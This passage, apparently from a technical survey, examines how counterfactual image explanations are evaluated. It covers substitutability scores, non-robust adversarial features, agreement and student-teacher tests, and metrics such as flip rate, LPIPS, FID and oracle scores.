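In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used the last internal layer of a classifier before its final answer. For an image x, this layer produces a list of numbers, g(x). They started from an unrelated training picture and adjusted its pixels to find the image x′ that minimises

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

The researchers then labelled x′ with the class of x. x′ still looked mostly like the unrelated starting picture when g came from an ordinary classifier, but came to look like x when g came from a robust one.

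They trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set of CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table below gives accuracy when an adversary is allowed to make changes half as large as in the main experiment.

| Training images | Accuracy | % of ceiling | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.25 | 100 | 4.49 |
| Built to match an ordinary classifier | 87.68 | 92 | 0.82 |
| Built to match a robust classifier | 85.40 | 90 | 48.20 |

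The images that look mislabelled would score slightly higher on substitutability than the ones a person can recognise. However, that order depends on where the search starts. When it started from random noise, accuracy was 45.60% with the ordinary classifier's features and 84.10% with the robust classifier's.

The last column shows that a new network gained some of the robust classifier's resistance to attack from the pictures alone. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so the pictures did not merely encode the old network's weights. Matching one model's features can put those features into a dataset, where another model can learn them.

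### Challenges to the result

Substitutability would rightly give a very low score to Nakkiran's network-specific changes, described earlier, because they contain almost no label information. The score can therefore separate invisible changes that help predict the class from those that exploit one network's quirks. Crawford and colleagues found that training augmentations undo most of the network-specific changes. This suggests one reason a new network learns so little from these changes, since it may rarely receive them intact.

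Nakkiran also made a task with no delicate features to exploit. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. For substitutability, it is enough that some do.

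Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the small changes also carried traces of robust features. He trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. With random targets, the model reached 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images, so robust features could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so he found no sign of leakage there.

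Leakage matters for the theory of non-robust features, but substitutability still fails as a test of visibility even when leakage occurs. For example, making a dog picture very slightly bluer might add a trace of "aeroplane", since aeroplanes often appear against the sky. That trace isn't easy to see, although a strong blue tint would be.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar effect without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and ran it on the CIFAR-10 training set. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these scored 49.7% on real test images. He concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them.

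Engstrom and colleagues accept the result but say that it supports their view. A mediocre classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels learns that association, which helps it recognise real frogs. If an evaluator labels transformed images with the explained classifier's own predictions, a network trained on them could get the same help, and some of the resulting score would come from cues that were already in the originals.

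*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives a geometric account that does not rely on the two kinds of feature. In this account, natural images lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Training first pulls the decision boundary close to the sheet, then dents it so that it passes a small distance ε below the images of cats, for example, and ε above those of guacamole.

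To make a network label a cat image "guacamole", an adversary moves the image down by 2ε, off the sheet and through the boundary. A new network trained on the moved images, now labelled "guacamole", puts its boundary ε above them. This is the same place as the first boundary, ε below where the images started, so real cat images fall on the "cat" side again. On this account, the change need not contain anything cat-like or guacamole-like. Shamir and colleagues note that their account doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation by features.

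### Later theory and tests

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the mathematics for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, assuming that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another. The change that pushes an image towards the target label t is

η = ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖

where xₖ and yₖ are the training images and their labels, and the λₖ are positive weights. What looks like noise is a blend of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

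The new network's decision is then the sum of two terms. One comes from the mislabelled pictures, and the other is the original classifier's decision rule multiplied by a positive factor. With random targets, the contributions of the mislabelled pictures largely cancel out as their number grows, so the original rule determines the decision for most test images. If every target is the opposite of the true label, the contributions do not cancel, and the proof needs a further assumption about which features classifiers tend to use. So the theory is weakest in the case that matches ExplainGAN. It also requires changes much smaller than those researchers normally use.

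Kumano and colleagues' experiments included two of the datasets that Samangouei and colleagues used to test ExplainGAN. With all ten classes and a limit on the total change, accuracy on MNIST was 92.9% for random targets and 38.4% for fixed ones. The corresponding figures were 54.8% and 25.1% on Fashion-MNIST, and 77.1% and 42.8% on CIFAR-10.

The same three researchers dropped the right-angle assumption in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), which covers any data distribution but only wide two-layer networks. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear rule can sort adversarial changes by label when a one-step attack on a nearly random two-layer network produces them. A network can evidently use a simple pattern in what looks like noise to a person.

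Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the invisible features are. They repeated the feature-matching construction, then trained networks on the resulting images in four ways. One was standard training with labels. In the other three, the networks learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers then used labels to train a simple linear classifier on the features each network had learned.

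Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy reached with real images, a ratio much like substitutability, and took the lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for images built from an ordinary classifier and 0.791 for images built from a robust one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one style of training.

An evaluator could use the same idea by retraining in several ways and reporting the lowest score. That would probably give many invisible changes a low score, because a network that learns without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern when a large object fills the picture. The score still wouldn't measure visibility, since radiologists can't see the traces of race in chest X-rays and these results don't imply that those traces would score low.

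### Does a small mask make a change visible?

The experiments show that a network can learn to recognise real objects from changes that mean nothing to a person, although researchers disagree about why this happens. A high substitutability score is evidence of information that a network can use, but a separate test is needed to find out whether people can see that information.

ExplainGAN requires a change to be localized but does not require it to be minimal. This is sensible, because a search for the smallest change usually ends in an adversarial example. But the generator is still free to make a very small change. A faint pattern inside a small mask would meet the requirement just as a pair of glasses would.

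Confining a change to a small area is weak protection by itself. When Kumano and colleagues changed only a few pixels, networks trained on the images with random targets still reached 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A few scattered pixels would do very well on Samangouei and colleagues' count of mask pixels but explain nothing to a viewer. With fixed targets, the case closest to ExplainGAN's, accuracy fell to 16.8% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so confining the change seems to remove most of its value there. However, a mask big enough for a pair of glasses allows many more pixels to change.

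The discriminators probably do more than the mask to keep ExplainGAN's changes visible, since a bare face with faint noise doesn't look much like a photograph of someone in glasses. But the discriminators are networks too, and may respond to patterns people can't see. Neither they nor the mask penalties measure what a viewer notices in the transformed image. A direct test would be to show people the transformed images without labels and ask which class each belongs to. People would presumably assign most of the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures to their original class, so those changes would fail the test.

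Passing such a test has a drawback if the explained classifier relies on invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of such a classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that methods which force explanations to look sensible hide part of what the model uses. They propose changing the classifier through robust training, which discourages it from using features that small changes can reverse. This lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.25% for their ordinary classifier to 90.83% for the robust one.

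## Does a high score show what this particular classifier uses?

No, because substitutability compares the retrained network's answers with the true labels, not with the explained classifier's answers. If there are two ways to predict an image's label, transformed images can score well because the retrained network learns the one that the explained classifier doesn't use.

### An example with two cues

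Suppose half the images show a disc and half show a square, and the label is the name of the shape. The background is blue behind 90% of the discs and green behind 90% of the squares. The classifier being explained ignores the shape and answers "disc" whenever the background is blue, so its accuracy is 90%.

Explainer A changes only the background. Explainer B changes the background and redraws the object in the shape that goes with the new class. Both have a flip rate of 100%, but A is more faithful because the classifier uses only the background. Someone looking at B's image pairs would reasonably conclude that the classifier also uses shape.

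An evaluator now replaces all the training images with transformed ones, labels each with its new class, and retrains. For simplicity, assume that the new network learns a single cue that fits its training set perfectly.

In A's images, the background always matches the new label, but the shape matches it only 10% of the time because A left the old shape in place. The network therefore learns the background. In B's images, both cues always match the new label, so the network can learn either.

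| Explainer | Cue the new network learns | Accuracy on real images | Substitutability | Agreement with the explained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Background | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | Shape | 100% | 111% | 90% |
| B | Background | 90% | 100% | 100% |

If the network learns shape from B's images, B gets the higher score even though it is the less faithful explainer. The ceiling here is the explained classifier's own accuracy, 90%. A network retrained on the real images would learn shape and reach 100%. Using that as the ceiling would give A a score of 90% and B a score of 100%, so B would still score higher.

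The last column gives the share of real images on which the new network and the explained classifier return the same answer, right or wrong. It reverses the order. But the third row shows that agreement doesn't always reveal the problem with B either. If the network happens to learn the background from B's images, its behaviour doesn't show that B also changed the shape.

The 90% agreement in the second row also looks better than it is. The two networks disagree on every image where shape and background conflict, and only on those images.

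### Finding one factor or two

*DISSECT*, the explanation method that Jain and colleagues compared with their own, provides a real test of this kind. It makes several series of images for each original, and each series is meant to change one "concept" by increasing amounts. During training, an extra network takes an original and an altered image and predicts which series the change came from. Training penalizes the generator when the prediction is wrong, which makes the series easier to tell apart.

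Besides substitutability, the paper scores explanations on four measures:

- **Importance:** how closely the explained classifier's output follows the output that the generator was asked to produce, and how often the image lands on the intended side of the boundary.
- **Realism:** the FID score, and whether a newly trained network can distinguish generated images from real ones.
- **Distinctness:** whether a newly trained network can tell which concept changed an image.
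- **Stability:** how much the altered image and the classifier's output change when the evaluator adds slight noise to the original.

The first experiment used 3D Shapes, 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that each show one object in a room. The researchers trained a classifier to accept a scene if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so they knew both factors behind its decisions. They compared DISSECT with EPE, the progressive exaggeration method of Singla and colleagues, and with EPE-mod, a version of EPE that can make more than one series. In the table, precision is the share of scenes accepted by the retrained network that should be accepted, and recall is the share of acceptable scenes that the network accepts.

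| Method | Factors found | Retrained accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPE | 1 of 2 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 100 |
| EPE-mod | 1 of 2 | 91.0 | 100 | 52.5 |
| DISSECT | 2 of 2 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |

Training on real scenes gives 100% accuracy, so the accuracies are also the substitutability scores. EPE scored 99.2% even though its pictures revealed only half of the rule.

The score did better with EPE-mod. Objects and floors in 3D Shapes each come in ten colours, so 19% of scenes qualify. A network that had learned only one of the two colours would accept 10/19 of these, or 52.6%, which is almost exactly the recall in the table. The network's 91.0% accuracy looks respectable even though it misses nearly half of the qualifying scenes, because always answering "no" would score 81%.

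It isn't clear why a network trained on EPE's images recognised both colours. Many of those images may have started as scenes that already qualified and kept their second colour. If so, the score reflected information that was in the training set but not in the changes a viewer was supposed to learn from.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a smile classifier on a set of CelebA faces built so that every smiling face had blond hair or bangs and every unsmiling face had dark hair and no bangs. One of DISSECT's series mainly turned the hair blond and the other added bangs. EPE makes only one series, and EPE-mod's two series came out the same. Yet retrained accuracy was 93.0% for EPE, 91.8% for EPE-mod and 91.9% for DISSECT.

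The ceiling comes from the paper's caption, which seems to list its numbers in the wrong order. It gives precision, recall and accuracy as 95.4%, 98.6% and 92.7%, but with that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least 93.8%. The table's columns list accuracy first, and the numbers are consistent in that order. They then correspond to a test set in which about 53% of the faces are smiling, which matches the rows for all three methods. The ceiling is therefore almost certainly 95.4%, which makes EPE 97.5% substitutable and DISSECT 96.3%.

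The paper reports no spread across runs, so a gap of about one point could be noise. The score didn't clearly favour EPE, but it also didn't reflect that EPE had missed one of the two biases.

DISSECT with no penalty for similar series is the same as EPE-mod, and it had a distinctness of 18.7% and a retrained accuracy of 91.8%. With a small penalty, distinctness rose to 82.3% while retrained accuracy fell to 81.1%.

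The third dataset, SynthDerm, shows the opposite result. It contains about 2,600 drawings of skin lesions, in which surgical markings are more common around melanomas. DISSECT found several real signs of melanoma as well as the markings, while EPE-mod found one vague concept. Retrained accuracy was 81.0% for DISSECT, 74.4% for EPE and 74.3% for EPE-mod. The caption has the same ordering problem as before. As a share of the corrected ceiling of 97.7%, the scores are 83% for DISSECT and 76% for the other two. Finding more factors can evidently raise the score when it adds variety that the retrained network needs.

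### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that makes the difference between the two targets precise. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. Anyone else learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of predictors that the reader is able to use:

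H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the correct answer y given the input x, and ∅ means no input. "inf" means the lowest value that any predictor in V can reach or approach. Usable information is how much the input improves the best available prediction.

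In the two-cue example, suppose that V contains predictors able to read either cue. With logarithms to base 2, the usable information in bits is:

| | About the true label | About the explained classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.53 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 0.53 |

A cue that always matches the target removes the whole bit of uncertainty. One that matches it 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits.

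Substitutability belongs in the first column because its target is the true label. The retrained network is one member of V, so its performance on real images gives a lower bound on the usable information they contain about the label. The ceiling is usually a better estimate of that information because it comes from training on real images. Substitutability therefore roughly measures how much of that information a network can learn to extract by training on transformed images.

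It is rough partly because accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the network is, while the definition uses probabilities. Also, Xu and colleagues' guarantees for estimates from samples depend on the training and test data coming from the same source, but substitutability is measured by training on one kind of image and testing on another.

Processing data, such as by decrypting a message, can increase usable information but not standard information. A generator that drew unusually clear glasses could make the class easier to learn from its images than from real photographs, which is another way for a score to exceed 100%.

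To measure classifier information, the evaluator would replace the label Y with F(X), the answer of the classifier being explained. The result is trivial for whole images, because if V includes that classifier, every image contains all the information needed to predict F(X). The measure is useful for separate cues, as in the second column.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which counts only what an input adds to a variable the predictor already has. If the predictor already has the true label, the background in the example adds 0.47 bits about the classifier's answer and the shape adds nothing. A test for classifier information has to detect that difference.

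### Agreement with the explained classifier

The simplest way to change the target is to compare the retrained network G with the explained classifier F on n real test images:

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1[G(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ)]

The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Computing it requires no new images or true labels.

Whether to measure the information this classifier uses or the information the image carries about the label depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about attribution methods, using credit scoring and biology as examples. A rejected borrower needs to know what the lender's model used, while a biologist may use a model only to find out which genes matter, and would then want the information about the label.

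An imitation can closely match a model's predictions and still do worse at the task than a simple model trained directly on the real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear model to imitate it. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in real costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs accounted for 78% of that variation, and the network accounted for 87%.

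High accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities. The student matched over 99% of the teacher's answers on an easy digit task, but only 86% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with the best of many training recipes. When the two networks were the same size, students that agreed more with the teacher were sometimes less accurate.

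The students disagreed with their teachers even on the pictures they had trained on. In one experiment where student and teacher had the same architecture, they agreed on 79% of those pictures after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student started close to the teacher's final weights. Stanton and colleagues conclude that training fails to find a solution that matches the teacher, even though one exists.

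*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, though on small datasets, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak link between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

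An evaluator therefore needs a separate ceiling for agreement, and could get one by training a network on real images labelled with the explained classifier's answers. If that network agrees with the classifier on 86% of test images, it would be unfair to expect 100% from transformed images.

An agreement score also needs a baseline, because two accurate classifiers must often agree. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy and another with 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if the models are unrelated. As a control, they trained student models on an unrelated teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

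The same control would work for explanations. The evaluator would make transformed images for a different classifier, train a network on them, and measure how often that network agrees with the first classifier. This agreement rate would be the floor. In the two-cue example, it would be 90% if the second classifier used shape. If the evaluator subtracted the floor, as with chance earlier, explainer A would score 100%, and explainer B would score 0% if its network learned shape.

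The score also depends on the choice of test images. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) studied simple models that imitate a classifier near one input. One such model matched the classifier better far from the input than close to it, and most of the test points were far away, so the average overstated how well the model matched near the input. The paper also recommends comparing each imitation with a reference predictor.

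In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring agreement only within a set distance of the decision boundary, since two models can have similar accuracy but quite different boundaries. When they split trained networks into smaller parts, the language models mostly kept their behaviour near the boundary, but the vision models often did not. The region near the boundary is a natural place to measure agreement when an explanation works by crossing it.

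Training on boundary-crossing examples can also shift the new model's boundary. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) try to copy a hidden model from its predictions and counterfactuals, mostly on tabular data such as credit records. Counterfactuals tend to lie just past the hidden model's boundary, but ordinary training places a new boundary some distance from its training examples. The copy's boundary therefore shifts, especially when the counterfactuals all come from one side, as they do when an evaluator replaces only one class. This shift could reduce the copy's agreement with the original model even when the counterfactuals are perfectly faithful.

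They address this with a training loss that treats counterfactuals differently from ordinary examples. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each counterfactual as a less typical example of both classes. Samangouei and colleagues' procedure does neither, but ExplainGAN's images may lie far enough from the boundary that this doesn't matter much.

Dissanayake and Dutta also prove how fast a copy can improve in the simple case where the boundary is convex and every counterfactual is the nearest possible one. With n counterfactuals and d input features, the copy's expected disagreement with the original classifier shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/(d − 1). With ten features, halving the disagreement takes about 23 times as many counterfactuals. With the 116,412 numbers in a CelebA photograph, that multiplier has more than 17,000 digits. The theorem averages over every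 possible input, and real photographs fill very little of that space, so a copy probably needs far fewer counterfactuals in practice.

An evaluator can also use a student without training it on the explanations. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) distils the explained classifier into a new network from a different random starting point, then counts how often the counterfactuals also cross the new network's decision boundary. Explainers A and B would both pass, since counterfactuals from either would change the prediction of a good student of the background classifier.

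### Teaching a student to imitate the classifier

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) score an explanation by how much it helps a student predict the teacher's answers. They compare the student to a university applicant who studies past admission decisions. If the committee's explanations are good, an applicant who reads them should predict future decisions better than one who sees only the outcomes.

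In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Some students learned from the teacher's answers alone, while others also received explanations that highlighted 10% of the words in each review. The test reviews came without explanations. The score is how much training with explanations increased the students' agreement with the teacher, so it doesn't use the true labels.

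| Explanation given in training | Agreement after 1,000 reviews | Agreement after 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Words that give away the answer by position | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME, a popular attribution method | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated gradients, another attribution method | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Words the teacher weighted most ("attention") | 93.9 | 95.2 |

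The third row is a deliberate cheat that highlights the first tenth of the review if the teacher's answer is "positive" and the next tenth if it is "negative". It would get a perfect score if the student saw explanations with the test reviews. Here it made the student worse, because the student is tested without them.

The ranking of methods depends somewhat on the student. Across different students and ways of using the explanations, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.95 when only settings such as the learning rate changed.

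Applied to images, this approach could use the pairing of each original with its altered copy, which substitutability discards. If a student gets ten real images from the two-cue example, labelled with the explained classifier's answers, there is a 35% chance that shape and background match in all ten. The student then can't tell which cue the classifier uses. A single pair from explainer A shows that it uses the background, because the background changed, the shape didn't, and the answer flipped. A pair from explainer B changes both cues, so the student still can't tell which one the classifier uses.

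With forty images, the chance of that ambiguity falls to 1.5%, so an explanation can add little. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar decline in a question-answering task, where explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples, by 2.9 with 4,000, and not at all with 16,000. A student-teacher score therefore means little unless we know how many examples the student was given.

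*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) also trains the explainer to make the student better at imitating the teacher. But explanations tuned for a network may not help people. When Pruthi and colleagues tried their test on 30 crowdworkers, average accuracy at guessing the teacher's answers was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites the contrast between these results and the automated ones as a sign that the automated test doesn't reproduce human results.

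A student can also learn about the task instead of the teacher. Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) measured how much each kind of learning helped. They asked language models questions about short passages, then had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to a second question on the same passage. Reading Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning for its first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama-3-8B's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models' answers.

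About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and the remaining 5.8 points were specific to Llama. Hong and Roth also trained student models, as Pruthi and colleagues did. The two tests gave consistent results for step-by-step reasoning, but their results were weakly or negatively correlated for explanations that quoted the most influential parts of the passage.

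## Which tests tell a meaningful crossing from an adversarial one?

Substitutability and the student tests all require training a new network. Most papers on counterfactual explanations use quicker scores, which need only the images and a few standard networks. The hard part is separating a face with glasses drawn on from a face with a faint pattern added, since both cross the decision boundary.

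### Whether the class changes, and how far the image moves

The most common score is the flip rate. With F for the explained classifier, x for an original image and x′ for its transformed copy:

flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[F(x′ᵢ) ≠ F(xᵢ)]

The flip rate exposes methods that don't work, but adversarial attacks score very well on it because they are designed only to flip the prediction. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), had a 100% flip rate on handwritten digits in *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025).

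With more than two classes, the formula also counts images that land in an unintended class. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) count only the images that reach the intended class.

The counterfactual transition score, COUT, measures how quickly the class changes. In the usual version, the evaluator ranks the pixels by how much they changed, copies them into the original in that order, and records the explained classifier's probabilities along the way:

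COUT = (average probability of the new class) − (average probability of the old class)

COUT runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the most heavily altered pixels are enough to change the classifier's prediction. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports COUT for smiles in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. DiME, an earlier method, flipped 90% of the predictions but had a COUT of −0.28, so the old class still scored higher on average along the path from the original image to the altered one. However, COUT depends only on the classifier being explained, so an adversarial pattern could score well if its most heavily altered pixels caused most of the change in the prediction.

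Papers usually add a distance, on the principle that an explanation shouldn't change more than it has to. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, use the sum of two common ones:

EN(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₁ + ‖x − x′‖₂

The first term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and the second is the square root of the sum of their squares. In one example, a handwritten seven has two altered copies, both meant to be nines. One looks like a nine. The other still looks like a seven, but it gets the better score because it is about ten times closer to the original.

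Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares the activations of a pretrained network instead of the pixels:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖²

Here aₗₚ is the normalised activation in layer l at position p, the layer has Hₗ × Wₗ positions, and the weights wₗ come from human judgments of similarity. LPIPS tracks what people notice much better than pixel distance does, so it is a strange score to minimise when the concern is changes people can't see.

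An unchanged image would get a perfect score of zero on both distances. Chowdhury and colleagues came close to this in an ablation that let their generator copy the source photograph's features without editing them. On CelebA-HQ faces with open or closed mouths, the copying version had an LPIPS of 0.02 and flipped 3% of the predictions, while the full version had an LPIPS of 0.05 and flipped 94%.

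Chowdhury and colleagues found that, during training, the usual penalty on distance from the original image led their generator to make adversarial examples. They replaced it with a penalty that keeps distances between images proportional to distances between the classifier's internal features.

### Whether the result looks real

Papers usually measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the score for image generators discussed earlier:

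FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID detects artefacts that appear across many images. It doesn't compare an image with its own original, so a generator could score well by returning realistic pictures of other people.

FID scores, where lower is better, are also too low when the transformed images share most of their pixels with the real images in the comparison. A variant called sFID reduces this problem by splitting the data in two and comparing the originals in one half with the transformed images in the other. This can change how methods rank. On CelebA-HQ smiles, Qiao and colleagues report an FID of 5.9 for ACE, which makes small, localised changes, and 15.8 for DiME. Their sFID scores are 38.2 for ACE and 26.8 for DiME.

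Two other scores, IM1 and IM2, use autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on a single class should reconstruct that class best:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

The subscripts show whether each autoencoder learned from the new class, the old class or all classes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values of IM1 and IM2 are better. IM1 is meant to detect whether the image resembles its new class more than its old one, and IM2 whether it fits both the new class and the dataset as a whole.

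Some digits are easier to reconstruct than others, which distorts IM1. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a one turned into a seven that scores twice as well as a one turned into a zero, although both look about equally realistic. A tiny change can also get a good score because it barely affects either reconstruction. IM2 gave an almost black picture a better score than a recognisable eight, presumably because the dark picture contained little to reconstruct.

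IM2 also depends on how the evaluator scales the pixels. One set of generated digits scored 0.17 with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.47 with values from 0 to 1 (both scores multiplied by 100). Published values differ by about a factor of ten, possibly for this reason alone.

### Second classifiers as judges

None of these scores was designed to detect adversarial changes. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two scores for that purpose, both based on the idea that adversarial changes tend to work on only one model. Nakkiran's network-specific changes are an extreme case, since they almost never worked on a new network.

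The first is the oracle score. An oracle O is a second, separately trained classifier, and the score is how often it agrees with the explained classifier about the transformed images:

oracle score = (1/n) · Σ 1[O(x′ᵢ) = F(x′ᵢ)]

Väth and colleagues object that this score also counts agreement on the wrong class. If a transformation fails and both networks still return the original class, the score goes up. They prefer to measure the share of images that the oracle puts in the intended class. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoid most of the problem by leaving out images whose predicted class didn't change.

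The second is the Label Variation Score, for datasets in which each image has several labels. It uses a separate oracle for each label l:

LVSₗ = (1/n) · Σ JS[Oₗ(xᵢ) ‖ Oₗ(x′ᵢ)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If a transformation adds makeup to a face, the score should be high for "makeup", perhaps raised for "lipstick", and low for "smiling". An adversarial change should have little effect on any of the three. The score doesn't cover features that nobody labelled, and someone has to decide which side effects are acceptable.

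### Comparing the scores

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested all these scores except COUT, LPIPS and sFID on three explanation methods. The first changes pixels directly by following the classifier's gradients, which give the direction of change that most affects its output. The second does much the same but steers the image towards a typical example of the new class. The third is generative and uses one invertible network to both classify and redraw images.

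The easiest dataset was FakeMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with random labels. Only ten pixels in the top-left corner indicate the label, so a correct explanation changes those pixels and leaves the digit unchanged. The other two datasets were ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ faces with or without makeup.

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Pixel distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
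| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 68.1% | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| FakeMNIST | Prototype | 84.1% | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| FakeMNIST | Generative | 100% | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 99.98% |
| MNIST | Gradient | – | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
| MNIST | Prototype | – | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
| MNIST | Generative | – | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 96.1% | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 82.8% |
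| CelebA-HQ | Prototype | 81.1% | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 32.8% |
| CelebA-HQ | Generative | 99.3% | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 89.9% |

On FakeMNIST, the generative method ranks first on every score. It ranks first on the Label Variation Score because it left the digits alone, while the other two methods altered them. But the correct change in this dataset is tiny, so judging the methods by closeness or by correctness favors the same one.

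On faces, pixel distance doesn't tell a meaningful crossing from an adversarial one. Visible makeup covers many pixels, so pixel distance favours the gradient method, 147 to 684, even though that method's changes are nearly invisible. IM1 and IM2 barely separate the three methods. FID favours the generative method on faces but the gradient method on MNIST, so it isn't reliable by itself.

The generative method has the highest oracle score every time, but its lead on faces is only seven points. About 83% of the gradient method's successful flips also got the intended label from the oracle. The score would have been far lower if those changes had no effect on the oracle. Many of the tiny changes therefore carried over to a second network, so a fairly high oracle score doesn't rule out changes that people can't see.

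The score also varies with the oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the MNIST pixels and trained a new oracle, the score for the same gradient-made digits fell from 73% to 48%. But the order of the three methods held on average across ten oracles with the same architecture and different random starts.

The generative method explained its own invertible network, while the other two explained an ordinary convolutional network, so some of the differences between the methods may come from the classifiers. The difference in architecture probably doesn't explain the generative method's lead on the oracle score, though, because the oracle had the same architecture as the convolutional network, which should have helped the gradient method's changes carry over.

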